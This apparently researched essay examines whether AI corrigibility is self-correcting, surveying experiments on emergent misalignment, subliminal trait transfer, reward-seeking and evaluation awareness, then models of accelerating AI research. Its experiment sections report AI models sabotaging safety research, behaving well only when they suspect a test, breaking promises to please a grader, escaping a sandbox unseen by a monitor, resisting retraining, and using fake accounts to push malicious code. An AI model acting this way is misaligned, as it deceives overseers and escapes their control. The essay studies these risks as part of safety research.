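He considers a proposal to go through those changes slowly, continually testing and retraining the AI as it does research. This keeps the tests closer to real use, but he expects it to fail for two reasons. First, the AI is by then a better researcher than any human, so if it discovers that it would rather not be corrigible, it can recognise a test and pass it. Second, retraining can still hide a fault without removing it. He also doubts that reading the AI's written reasoning would help enough, since a system does not write about a motive it has not yet discovered.

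Others make a more limited case for the engineers' loop, arguing that better tools for inspecting a network's internals and better theories of how training generalises would improve the odds by catching more faults. Gillen agrees, but says that the gains level off quickly, so what matters is how much risk remains when they do. After working through several imagined designs, he concludes that corrigibility is almost certain not to survive. He admits that someone using this method may imagine absurd flaws when looking for hidden ones, or overlook real flaws when picturing the intended design, so his estimate deserves much less weight than his description of the mechanism.

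The best reply came from a commenter who asked why the AI couldn't, in the period between the lake and the storm, notice a problem as it starts and report it while it still wants to. Gillen concedes that this could happen when a change is gradual, as when an AI slowly comes to know more than its overseer. But he expects many changes to be sudden, because a person who stops endorsing a habit usually does so at once. The commenter answers that people often keep such habits for years, and that religious believers often lose their faith in stages, with many chances to talk to a pastor. Gillen accepts the comparison in part but thinks a powerful AI would have far more ways to change itself, and more reason to do so.

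The ship story leaves out gradual testing. Another commenter suggests taking the ship out to sea for half an hour on a calm day, studying the measurements, and going a little further next time. Engineers in many fields test this way, and if each small step revealed the next faults, Gillen's argument would be weaker. But an AI, unlike a ship, may be able to detect when it is being tested. Gradual testing therefore works for AI only if the AI behaves the same way in tests as in real use, or if its developers can see when it does not. Experiments on current models, described in the next section, bear on both conditions.

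### Correctable by whom?

Even a perfectly corrigible AI follows a principal who can change their mind. Wei Dai asked Christiano whether the AI should be corrigible to the person as they were when they first switched it on, or as they are now. Christiano answered that it has to be the current person, since otherwise there is no basin of attraction. Both recognised that the basin can then move as the person changes, and that the AI can help to move it.

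In Dai's example, an honest AI offers to set out the arguments for valuing something its principal does not yet value. Its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased, and because it presents the arguments clearly, they are very persuasive. The principal asks questions, gets honest answers and ends up holding a mistaken value. The AI then faithfully serves that value, and nothing corrects either of them. After a hundred such shifts, each of one unit in a random direction, a principal would typically be about ten units from where they started, but a consistent bias in the AI could move them a hundred units.

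Christiano accepts most of this but considers it a separate and less urgent problem. He wants an AI that influences people's values only in ways they want, and he does not expect any AI to remove the possibility of moral error. He suggests that changes in work, schooling and family life over the past few centuries may have altered people's values against their wishes more than AI will. Dai says he wants only an AI that is as good at moral reasoning as it is at science and persuasion, not an end to moral error.

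Harms considers manipulation the hard part of corrigibility and wants the AI to have a strong aversion to it. A commenter on his work shows how hard it would be to train that aversion, using the example of a set of pictures that changes the preferences of anyone who sees them. The AI might treat the viewer as the victim of an attack, or as someone whose preferences have legitimately changed. Either kind of AI would look the same in training until it was clever enough to make the pictures.

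### Do human values have a basin too?

Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) poses a dilemma for Christiano's argument. A person and a corrigible AI together form a larger agent, which may have a distorted version of the person's true values, if there are such things. For example, people overrate the ideology of their time, and powerful people often pick advisers who agree with them. If the pair is to end up with good values, something must correct the human as well as the AI, so human values need their own basin of attraction. But if they have one, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start with errors and still converge on them, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage over that approach.

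Harms sees little sign of such a basin, since people with unusual preferences seldom try to get rid of them and often make sacrifices to defend them. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, is more hopeful. He suspects that human values and corrigibility both have basins that are thick in some dimensions and very thin in others. An AI that worked out values roughly as careful people do could use its best current principles of reasoning to look for mistakes in its reasoning, including in those principles. If it started close enough to the right answer, it might remove errors faster than it introduced them.

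A basin with thin dimensions can still be useful, but its average width is a poor guide to safety. If it is ten units wide in 999 directions and a hundredth of a unit wide in the last, safety depends on how often errors fall in that last direction. Christiano's caveat about likely errors leads to the same conclusion. Dai doubts that people will be as careful as Demski's version requires. In 2022 he estimated that three full-time researchers were working on the relevant philosophical questions, and he called that estimate generous.

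Another commenter defends corrigibility by arguing that a principal's mistaken values do lasting damage only if they become permanent, and that a corrigible AI at least leaves room for later correction. Dai is not convinced, because a principal who dislikes hearing objections could use a corrigible AI to make a mistake permanent. He thinks an AI that learns values might be safer, since people could inspect what it had learned about its overseer's attitude to criticism and might see the danger sooner.

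### What Harms withdrew

Harms's 2024 proposal included a mathematical measure of how much power an AI gives its principal, and he now regards the measure as a catastrophic failure. For a set of values, v, it compared how well v was satisfied in two imagined cases. In the first, the principal acted as if they held v, though their real values were different. In the second, they acted on their real values. The AI's score was the first result minus the second.

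Harms expected this measure to reward obedience, since an obedient AI promotes v when someone's actions call for it. But an AI can also raise its score by making the second case worse. It can easily tell the two cases apart, because the person's actions match their real values only in the second. The highest-scoring AI therefore obeys people whose actions don't match their values and makes the world as bad as possible for people whose actions do. Real people's actions mostly match their values, so the measure rewards an AI for ruining the world. Harms found the flaw himself while working on a toy problem, and no other researcher who read the work seems to have noticed it.

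He retracted two more claims after talking with Gillen and others. He now thinks the image of a basin made careful step-by-step improvement look easier than it is likely to be. He also expects that, without a much better theory of how minds work, developers will run out of visible faults to fix long before an AI is corrigible enough to withstand new conditions.

He still thinks corrigibility is the best target for anyone who insists on building very powerful AI, though he would prefer that nobody built it yet. Corrigibility is simpler than human values, and developers have a better chance of recovering from a near miss. He also still thinks corrigibility should be the AI's only goal. He thinks repeated testing and repair could work if engineers had a good theory of which stresses to expect and which warning signs to look for.

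A reviewer of *0. CAST* takes a position between the original claim and the retraction, arguing that the advantage is weaker and less reliable than the basin metaphor suggests, but still important. This is probably the most that the arguments support. An AI that does not resist repair is better than one that does, even if the repairs never make it fully corrigible.

Potham and Harms treat the basin as a hypothesis. They propose to train models with corrigibility as the only goal, at sizes from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and to check whether the trait survives further training and deliberate attack. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal by then. Even the full programme would mainly test whether corrigibility lasts in models that already have it. To find the edge of a basin, researchers would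 also have to start similar models at different distances from corrigibility, put them through the same rounds of repair, and see which improve.

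## What experiments show about AI systems under correction

If there is a basin of attraction around corrigibility, a slightly flawed model should move back towards good behaviour after a disturbance, help people remove the flaw when asked, and, if it helps produce a new model, pass on fewer flaws than it has. The most relevant experiments had other aims, and most measured misbehaviour in general, so they test these predictions only indirectly.

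### Disturbance and return

Training a language model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and also got it by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

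Training on secure code also reversed the misalignment in the model that had learned insecure code. The model was tested with 44 prompts likely to draw out bad behaviour. After 35 training steps, using 120 examples, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, left 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

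The developers trained the model in both directions, first on bad data and then on good, so its recovery does not show that it returns to good behaviour by itself. If good behaviour were a basin, the same amount of training should move the model further towards it than away from it. Comparing 120 good examples with 6,000 bad ones does not show this, since far fewer than 6,000 might also have done the damage. There is also evidence that models move easily in both directions, more like a switch than a basin. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on four models with published weights that adjusted single features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm or deception. Adjusting one feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62 per cent of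 answers, and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misalignment.

The repaired model had also started far from good behaviour, so developers could fix this kind of fault without starting close to the target. The repair did not depend on the model's cooperation, because fine-tuning changes a network's parameters whether or not the model would accept the change. This is encouraging for the engineers' loop, in which people do most of the correcting, but it is not evidence of a basin boundary.

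Across a wider range of misbehaviour, retraining made every type less common, but after 180 steps some were still more common than they had been originally. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The unrelated data therefore seems to have stopped the fault from spreading without fully removing it. Wang and colleagues say their result applies only to this type of misalignment.

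One of their preliminary findings suggests the opposite. A version of GPT-4o without the usual safety training had a narrow flaw, in that it sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made it do this more often.

Some repairs fail when training continues. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that one published method, which penalises the internal features linked to misalignment during training, fails by the second pass through the data because the misalignment arises by another route. Another method fails because training changes how the model represents the same trait. A stricter method, which removes the relevant part of the network's activity altogether, still worked after a second pass. A successful repair therefore has to restore good behaviour and preserve it while developers train the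 model for other purposes.

Developers may not notice a flaw. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of good and bad examples, and found misaligned answers once a quarter of the health advice was wrong or three-quarters of the code was insecure. An internal feature associated with toxic characters was much more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, though the test still found no misalignment. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on programming problems scored zero on the main misalignment test, yet it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. These are small, real examples of the hidden faults that worry Gillen. They also suggest that looking inside a network can reveal some faults before they show up in its answers.

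### Asking a model to help

A corrigible model is willing to be corrected as well as easy to change, and fine-tuning does not test that willingness. Tests of whether models help with safety research come closer to measuring it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that newer models refused to help with such research substantially less often than earlier ones. But in the same series of tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the company's earlier Opus 4.6, and its written reasoning was significantly more likely to differ from what it then told people. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either.

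A model that helps with safety research in general might still object to research on its own flaws, like the AI in Byrnes's example that protects its exception for frogs. Some models have resisted retraining in tests. AISI tested only a limited number of scenarios, and could not rule out that the models behaved better because they recognised they were being tested.

### What a new model inherits

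The third prediction concerns what new models inherit from older ones. Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, after filtering out anything undesirable. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) showed that this filtering can fail completely.

Researchers first made a misaligned "teacher" by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code. The teacher then wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences. The researchers removed those that did not fit the format or contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and kept 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the "student", on these examples. Almost 10 per cent of the student's answers to innocuous questions were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4.1 and less than 1 per cent for students of aligned teachers.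 The researchers call this effect subliminal learning, and it also occurs with harmless traits. Training a student on numbers from a teacher that liked owls raised the share of its answers naming the owl as its favourite animal from 12 to more than 60 per cent.

A more realistic version used worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The filter removed every wrong answer and every solution that another model judged even slightly suspicious, which together made up 56 per cent of the misaligned teacher's output. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time, and some endorsed murder or the elimination of humanity.

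The mathematics explains how this can happen without any message in the numbers. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. For any inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each parameter. A student that takes one small step to copy those outputs moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between its move and the teacher's is

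Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. Except in rare cases where it is exactly zero, a small step of copying the teacher on any subject moves the student's parameters partly in the direction that the teacher's own training took. The student therefore also gets slightly better at whatever that training rewarded, though the proof does not say that it comes to resemble the teacher in every other way. The argument needs the same starting point, and so did the experiments. Students built on a different base model did not reliably pick up the trait. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed traits to each other, but those two reportedly share a starting point.

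Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. It examines models with published weights, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues' theorem does not depend on LoRA, but it covers only a single small training step. They also found that some animal preferences did not transfer in some models, and could not identify why.

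The basin claim depends on what share of a flaw survives each generation. An experiment with one teacher and one student cannot show whether that share stays below one over a longer chain. Christiano's argument also requires the teacher to try to make the student better than itself, which this teacher was not doing. The experiment does show that a model can unintentionally pass on a flaw through data that looks clean to people and to other models. A corrigible AI trying to build a better successor could do the same. Giving the successor a different base model should help, and developers could also look for ways to repair the damage afterwards. Cloud and colleagues leave open whether training on good examples would repair it.

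### Which way training pushes

In the previous section's simple model of repair, the basin disappeared if each round of work introduced too many new faults. Most of developers' work on an AI system is meant to make it more capable, so it matters whether that work adds faults or removes them.

Much AI training is reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

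A team from Apollo Research and OpenAI used saved copies from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. A language model wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other set reverses the two. The team trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies a programming task that requires a certain tool, which the model must promise a supervisor not to use.

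| Stage of o3's training | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. It looked better than the early version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who made it obvious that honesty scored well would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

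The same pattern appeared in a second honesty test, about falsifying reports. Averaged over 14 tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early version did. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and left out the grader, the model's behavior changed much less between stages, so it had not simply become more responsive to documents. However, the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main tests, and all the tests involved writing code. The experiment also does not show how much of the drift later safety training would have removed.

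Højmark and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training may not remove much reward-seeking. If a reward-seeking model misbehaves and developers train against it, the model may only learn that graders mark down this behaviour in this situation. Its preferences would then stay the same, and training could no longer penalise them once its answers were right. Other kinds of training can make the problem worse. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tasks shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of the model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

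A trait can spread in reinforcement learning because it was common to begin with. In the simplest form of the method, each habit has a score that determines how often the model uses it, and training raises the score at the rate

p(r − r̄)

where p is the habit's share of attempts, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose a model does what its developers meant in 10 per cent of attempts and aims to please the grader in 5 per cent. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns nothing. The average reward is 0.15, so the first score rises at 0.085 and the second at half that rate, and the commoner habit pulls further ahead. If the two had started in the opposite proportions, pleasing the grader would have pulled ahead instead. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. It gives training a basin boundary of its own,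 at equal shares in this example, and is a reason to get a model's character right before reinforcement learning begins.

The boundary moves when some habits are more useful than others. Pleasing the grader is rewarded on every graded task, while a habit suited to one task is rewarded only on that task. In the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training tasks are varied enough. Doing what developers meant applies just as widely, but it earns less reward whenever the grader's score departs from what they intended.

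Teun van der Weij and colleagues have begun to make such arguments more rigorous. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it against real training runs. The framework too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. If developers can measure those pressures for corrigibility, they could learn before finishing a planned training run whether it would push a model out of the basin.

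### When a model suspects a test

A weakness of all the behavioural evidence so far is that a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), in 96 per cent of runs a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. But suppose a model behaved well whenever it considered that possibility and badly whenever it did not. If it considered it in 96 per cent of runs, an evaluator would need about 74 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any bad behaviour. If the model misbehaved in only a tenth of the remaining runs, the evaluator would need about 750. Repeating the same scenario would not provide independent runs, because a clue that reveals the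 test in one run would probably reveal it in the others.

Anthropic has examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In 43 per cent of the company's audit transcripts, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice, according to the blogger cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 per cent. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, which is what a reader of the audit would most need to know.

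A model's written reasoning might reveal why it behaves well, but is becoming a less reliable guide. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports further results from AISI's study. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of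 all runs. This test measures ability, since AISI had asked for the escape and turned off the model's safeguards. The study's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested.

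Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour, which deserves less weight when the model suspects that the setting is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it thinks the setting is simulated.

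Better experiments can make it harder for models to tell that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues put the false beliefs into training data partly because a model can recognise a statement in the prompt as a test. When they stated the grader's preference openly, one model identified it as a trap and did what OpenAI's leaders wanted instead. Researchers can also check a model's internal features for signs that it recognises a test, if they know which features to watch.

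### Results that would confirm or refute the basin

A convincing test would begin with models that are nearly corrigible by a measure fixed in advance. Researchers would disturb them in several ways, for instance with insecure code, bad advice and long training under a faulty grader. They would also plant flaws without telling the repair team, because otherwise nobody could count the flaws that remain after the repair.

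The basin claim would gain strong support if slightly disturbed models recovered and similar models that were severely disturbed did not. Models would also have to recover more when they helped with the repairs than when people made the same repairs without them, since otherwise the training method would explain the recovery. The planted flaws should shrink along with the known ones. The flaws should also keep shrinking over several generations in which each model helped build the next, even as the models gained abilities, worked on unfamiliar tasks and saw no sign that anyone was watching.

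Several results would count heavily against the threshold argument. The models' help might make no difference to the repairs. Models might help remove most flaws but protect the ones that affect their goals. Or each generation might need more repair than the last, even though the first was close to corrigible. One model that failed to return to corrigibility after a large disturbance would prove little, because the disturbance could have pushed it past the threshold. But there would be no threshold if the models still got steadily worse as researchers made the disturbances smaller and smaller.

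## When AI research by AI would sustain its own acceleration

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

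In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why the process would repeat. A machine more intelligent than any human can design a better machine than any human can. If humans designed that machine, it can therefore design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers allows that disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop machines from using this ability.

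The argument shows that each machine can be better than the last, but not how much better or how long the next design will take. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, its successor 110, and the next two 115 and 117.5. If the gains keep halving, every machine improves on its designer but none reaches 120. Or suppose each machine gains 10 points but takes twice as long to design as the one before. If the first design takes a year, ten of them take 1,023 years. Good's conclusion needs the further premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and thinks that denying it may be the most promising way to resist the argument.

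Machines usually build things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and sometimes evolve into more complex forms. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann suggested that there is a critical size of complexity, though he had no exact definition of complexity. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his suggestion that each machine below this size builds something simpler, while above it the process can become "explosive", but only if someone arranges it properly.

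### Better researchers and harder research

Better AI can do more research, but the easiest discoveries tend to come first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers that only write papers. At first there is one, which writes a paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers.

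If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and so on. These times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model reaches infinity. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating is where the number of papers needed doubles each time.

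Economists have a more general model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. For AI, let A be the efficiency of the software and L the amount of research labour. Efficiency then improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for overall productivity. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or need coordinating. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

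growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, it falls by about 29 per cent with each doubling of A. Steady growth therefore needs more and more researchers, and Jones argued that a growing population had supplied them.

AI could supply them faster. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling its efficiency doubles the labour available, so L is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

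A^(λ−β)

This rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above one. The returns to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, using the human effort behind past improvements. The next section covers these estimates.

In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the previous one. With β at 0.75, r is 0.8 and each takes about 11 per cent longer. If the first doubling takes a month in both cases, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes about 7.5 months in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so few people would experience the second case as a fizzle, although it technically is one.

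The symbol r can refer to two different quantities. One is λ/β, which is 1.2 and 0.8 in the two examples. Ord instead uses r for the exponent on A in the combined equation, 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 and 0.85. The two quantities are always on the same side of one, but putting one into a formula meant for the other gives the wrong speed.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) accounts for this by multiplying λ by a third exponent, α, which is smaller when extra labour helps less without extra computing power. If α is 0.5 in the first example, r drops from 1.2 to 0.6 and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows down instead of accelerating when the supply of computing power is fixed.

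Whether the acceleration would sustain itself therefore depends heavily on how much computing power limits research. Past improvements in AI software came while computing power was growing quickly, and they may have depended on that growth. But more efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments, and small experiments can stand in for large ones. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

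Because A is efficiency, the AI workforce in the model grows without becoming more intelligent, so this is not strictly an intelligence explosion. Ord calls it a "labour explosion" and treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Four events that are easy to confuse

Full automation of AI research means that AI does all the work people used to do. Cunningham and colleagues separate this from automatability, which means that AI could make equally good improvements at the same cost. Regulation or slow adoption might keep people in their jobs after research becomes automatable. Full automation is neither sufficient for acceleration, as the example with r at 0.8 shows, nor necessary, because a strong enough loop can include human researchers.

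Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate rises while outside inputs are held fixed, but it can still be modest. For example, the growth rate could keep rising from 10 per cent a year towards 20 per cent without ever passing it.

That would not count as growth faster than exponential in Ord's sense, which requires a quantity to eventually overtake every exponential. The quantity in the example never overtakes an exponential that grows at 21 per cent a year. Growth can also be faster than exponential without sustaining itself, if investors keep supplying staff and computers at an increasing rate.

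The fourth event is growth to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this, though most authors use it more loosely. Ord gives the exact condition. Suppose A improves at a rate f(A) that is always positive. A small step dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up all the steps from the starting level A₀ gives the time to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

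If this total is finite, A grows without limit before t*. For f(A) = A^1.1, starting from 1, the total is 10. For f(A) = A log A, the running total is log(log A) plus a constant, which rises very slowly but has no upper limit. A therefore never reaches infinity in finite time, even though it eventually overtakes every exponential.

| Rate of improvement, f(A) | Growth rate as A rises | Path of A over time | Infinite in finite time? |
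|---|---|---|---|
| A^0.85 | Falls | Roughly t^6.7 | No |
| A | Stays the same | Exponential | No |
| A log A | Rises | Exponential of an exponential | No |
| A^1.1 | Rises | Proportional to 1/(t* − t)^10 | Yes |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart by speed. With natural logarithms and the same constant in front, A log A is larger from A = 3 until A reaches about 3 quadrillion, so anyone comparing growth rates in that range would pick the wrong system as the one heading for infinity.

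Ord thinks A log A is a plausible form. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, the two effects multiply. In a continuous model, though, ideas need to become only slightly harder to find for growth to fall back below this narrow band.

Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. In physics, an infinity in a model usually marks the point where the model stops applying, and something would run out before t*. Some measures, however, can reach infinity harmlessly. An infinite average time between mistakes, for example, only means that a system is 100 per cent reliable. Ord puts the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in roughly this category. It measures the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of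 that kind, but the system could still lack abilities that those tasks do not require.

### The time one cycle takes

The argument so far assumes that each improvement feeds back into research instantly. Real AI development goes in steps, because a new training method doesn't affect research until someone has used it to train a new model. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement in determining whether growth reaches infinity.

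Suppose each cycle adds A² to A. Starting from 2, A grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The equivalent continuous model reaches infinity after half a cycle, but the stepwise model never does, because any finite period contains a finite number of cycles and each adds a finite amount. When cycle time is fixed, the range between exponential growth and growth to infinity is therefore no longer narrow, since it includes every case where the increase rises more than proportionally with A.

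Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles of improvement shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over designing them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and all the doublings together take four years. If the cycles instead lasted 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit, so only a finite number would be complete by any given date.

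If the cycles shorten fast enough, the improvements need not get larger. Adding 1 each time is enough, because infinitely many additions take place in a finite time. This is why Chalmers separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Machines could think faster and faster without becoming more intelligent in any other way, or they could become more intelligent at a constant speed.

The loops that improve AI run at very different speeds. According to Ord, replacing the most advanced chipmaking technology takes decades and improving the main training run takes months, but a model can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. He doubts that the fastest loops could go far alone, because a model that keeps rewriting its scaffold will probably run out of useful changes unless someone improves the model too.

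Forethought is more optimistic about shortening the slow loops. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, developers could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. On this view, retraining models would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Ord accepts that training could become much faster but expects every useful loop to have some minimum length.

If the cycle of AI improvement has a minimum length, growth would accelerate only until the cycle reaches it. For example, if each cycle improves AI by 10 per cent, and the cycle shortens from a year to a minimum of a month, annual growth rises from 10 per cent to 214 per cent and stays there. Growth is therefore exponential before and after the period of acceleration. Ord considers this sequence quite plausible, with a final slowdown as AI approaches some limit. These limits would not make the change safe, since even a one-off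 tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Why fast progress is a poor sign

Burtsev's reproduction number is useful for separating the speed of progress from the strength of the loop. Burtsev measures AI research ability on a logarithmic scale, so that equal steps are equal percentage improvements in the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks. A step forward makes AI a better researcher, which raises research productivity at a rate a. Only a fraction χ of that benefit survives review, testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. The same step also uses up some of the easier discoveries, which lowers productivity at a rate σ. The reproduction number is

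χa/σ

If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, the number is 0.75. Raising χ to 0.8 increases it to 1.2 without making the AI any smarter. A company could raise χ by checking and adopting AI-written improvements more efficiently, even if people still do the checking. A fully autonomous system could have a low χ if most of its ideas failed their tests.

In the special case where AI does all the research and the exponents stay constant, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, and the reproduction number equals r. The more general version can change as AI improves, and shows which part of the loop is responsible for the change.

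More money, staff or computing power can make research faster without changing this number. They multiply the whole rate of progress, so the company gets the benefits of better AI sooner but also meets the harder problems sooner. A rich laboratory with a reproduction number of 0.7 may improve faster than a poor one at 1.1. Fast progress is therefore not sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. (Computing power does affect the number if it also raises a or χ, for example by removing a shortage of experiments.)

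Progress doesn't have to be fast either, since a loop with a reproduction number just above one may take years to make a visible difference. Suppose a discovery puts AI slightly ahead of its expected path. If the reproduction number is above one, that lead grows, but Burtsev shows that its growth rate can never exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. With a reproduction number of 1.05 and a delay of six months, the lead takes at least seven years to double, however much anyone spends. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and the same delay, it could double in about ten months. At Chicago Pile-1, which Eliezer Yudkowsky has used as an analogy for self-improving AI, the reaction grew rapidly with a reproduction number barely above one because its cycles were so short.

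### How the acceleration can end

A reproduction number above one can later fall below it. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit, and that research gets harder in inverse proportion to the distance left. Halfway to the limit, the difficulty σ has doubled, and nine-tenths of the way there, it has grown tenfold. The reproduction number must eventually fall below one unless the benefit of better AI researchers also grows without limit.

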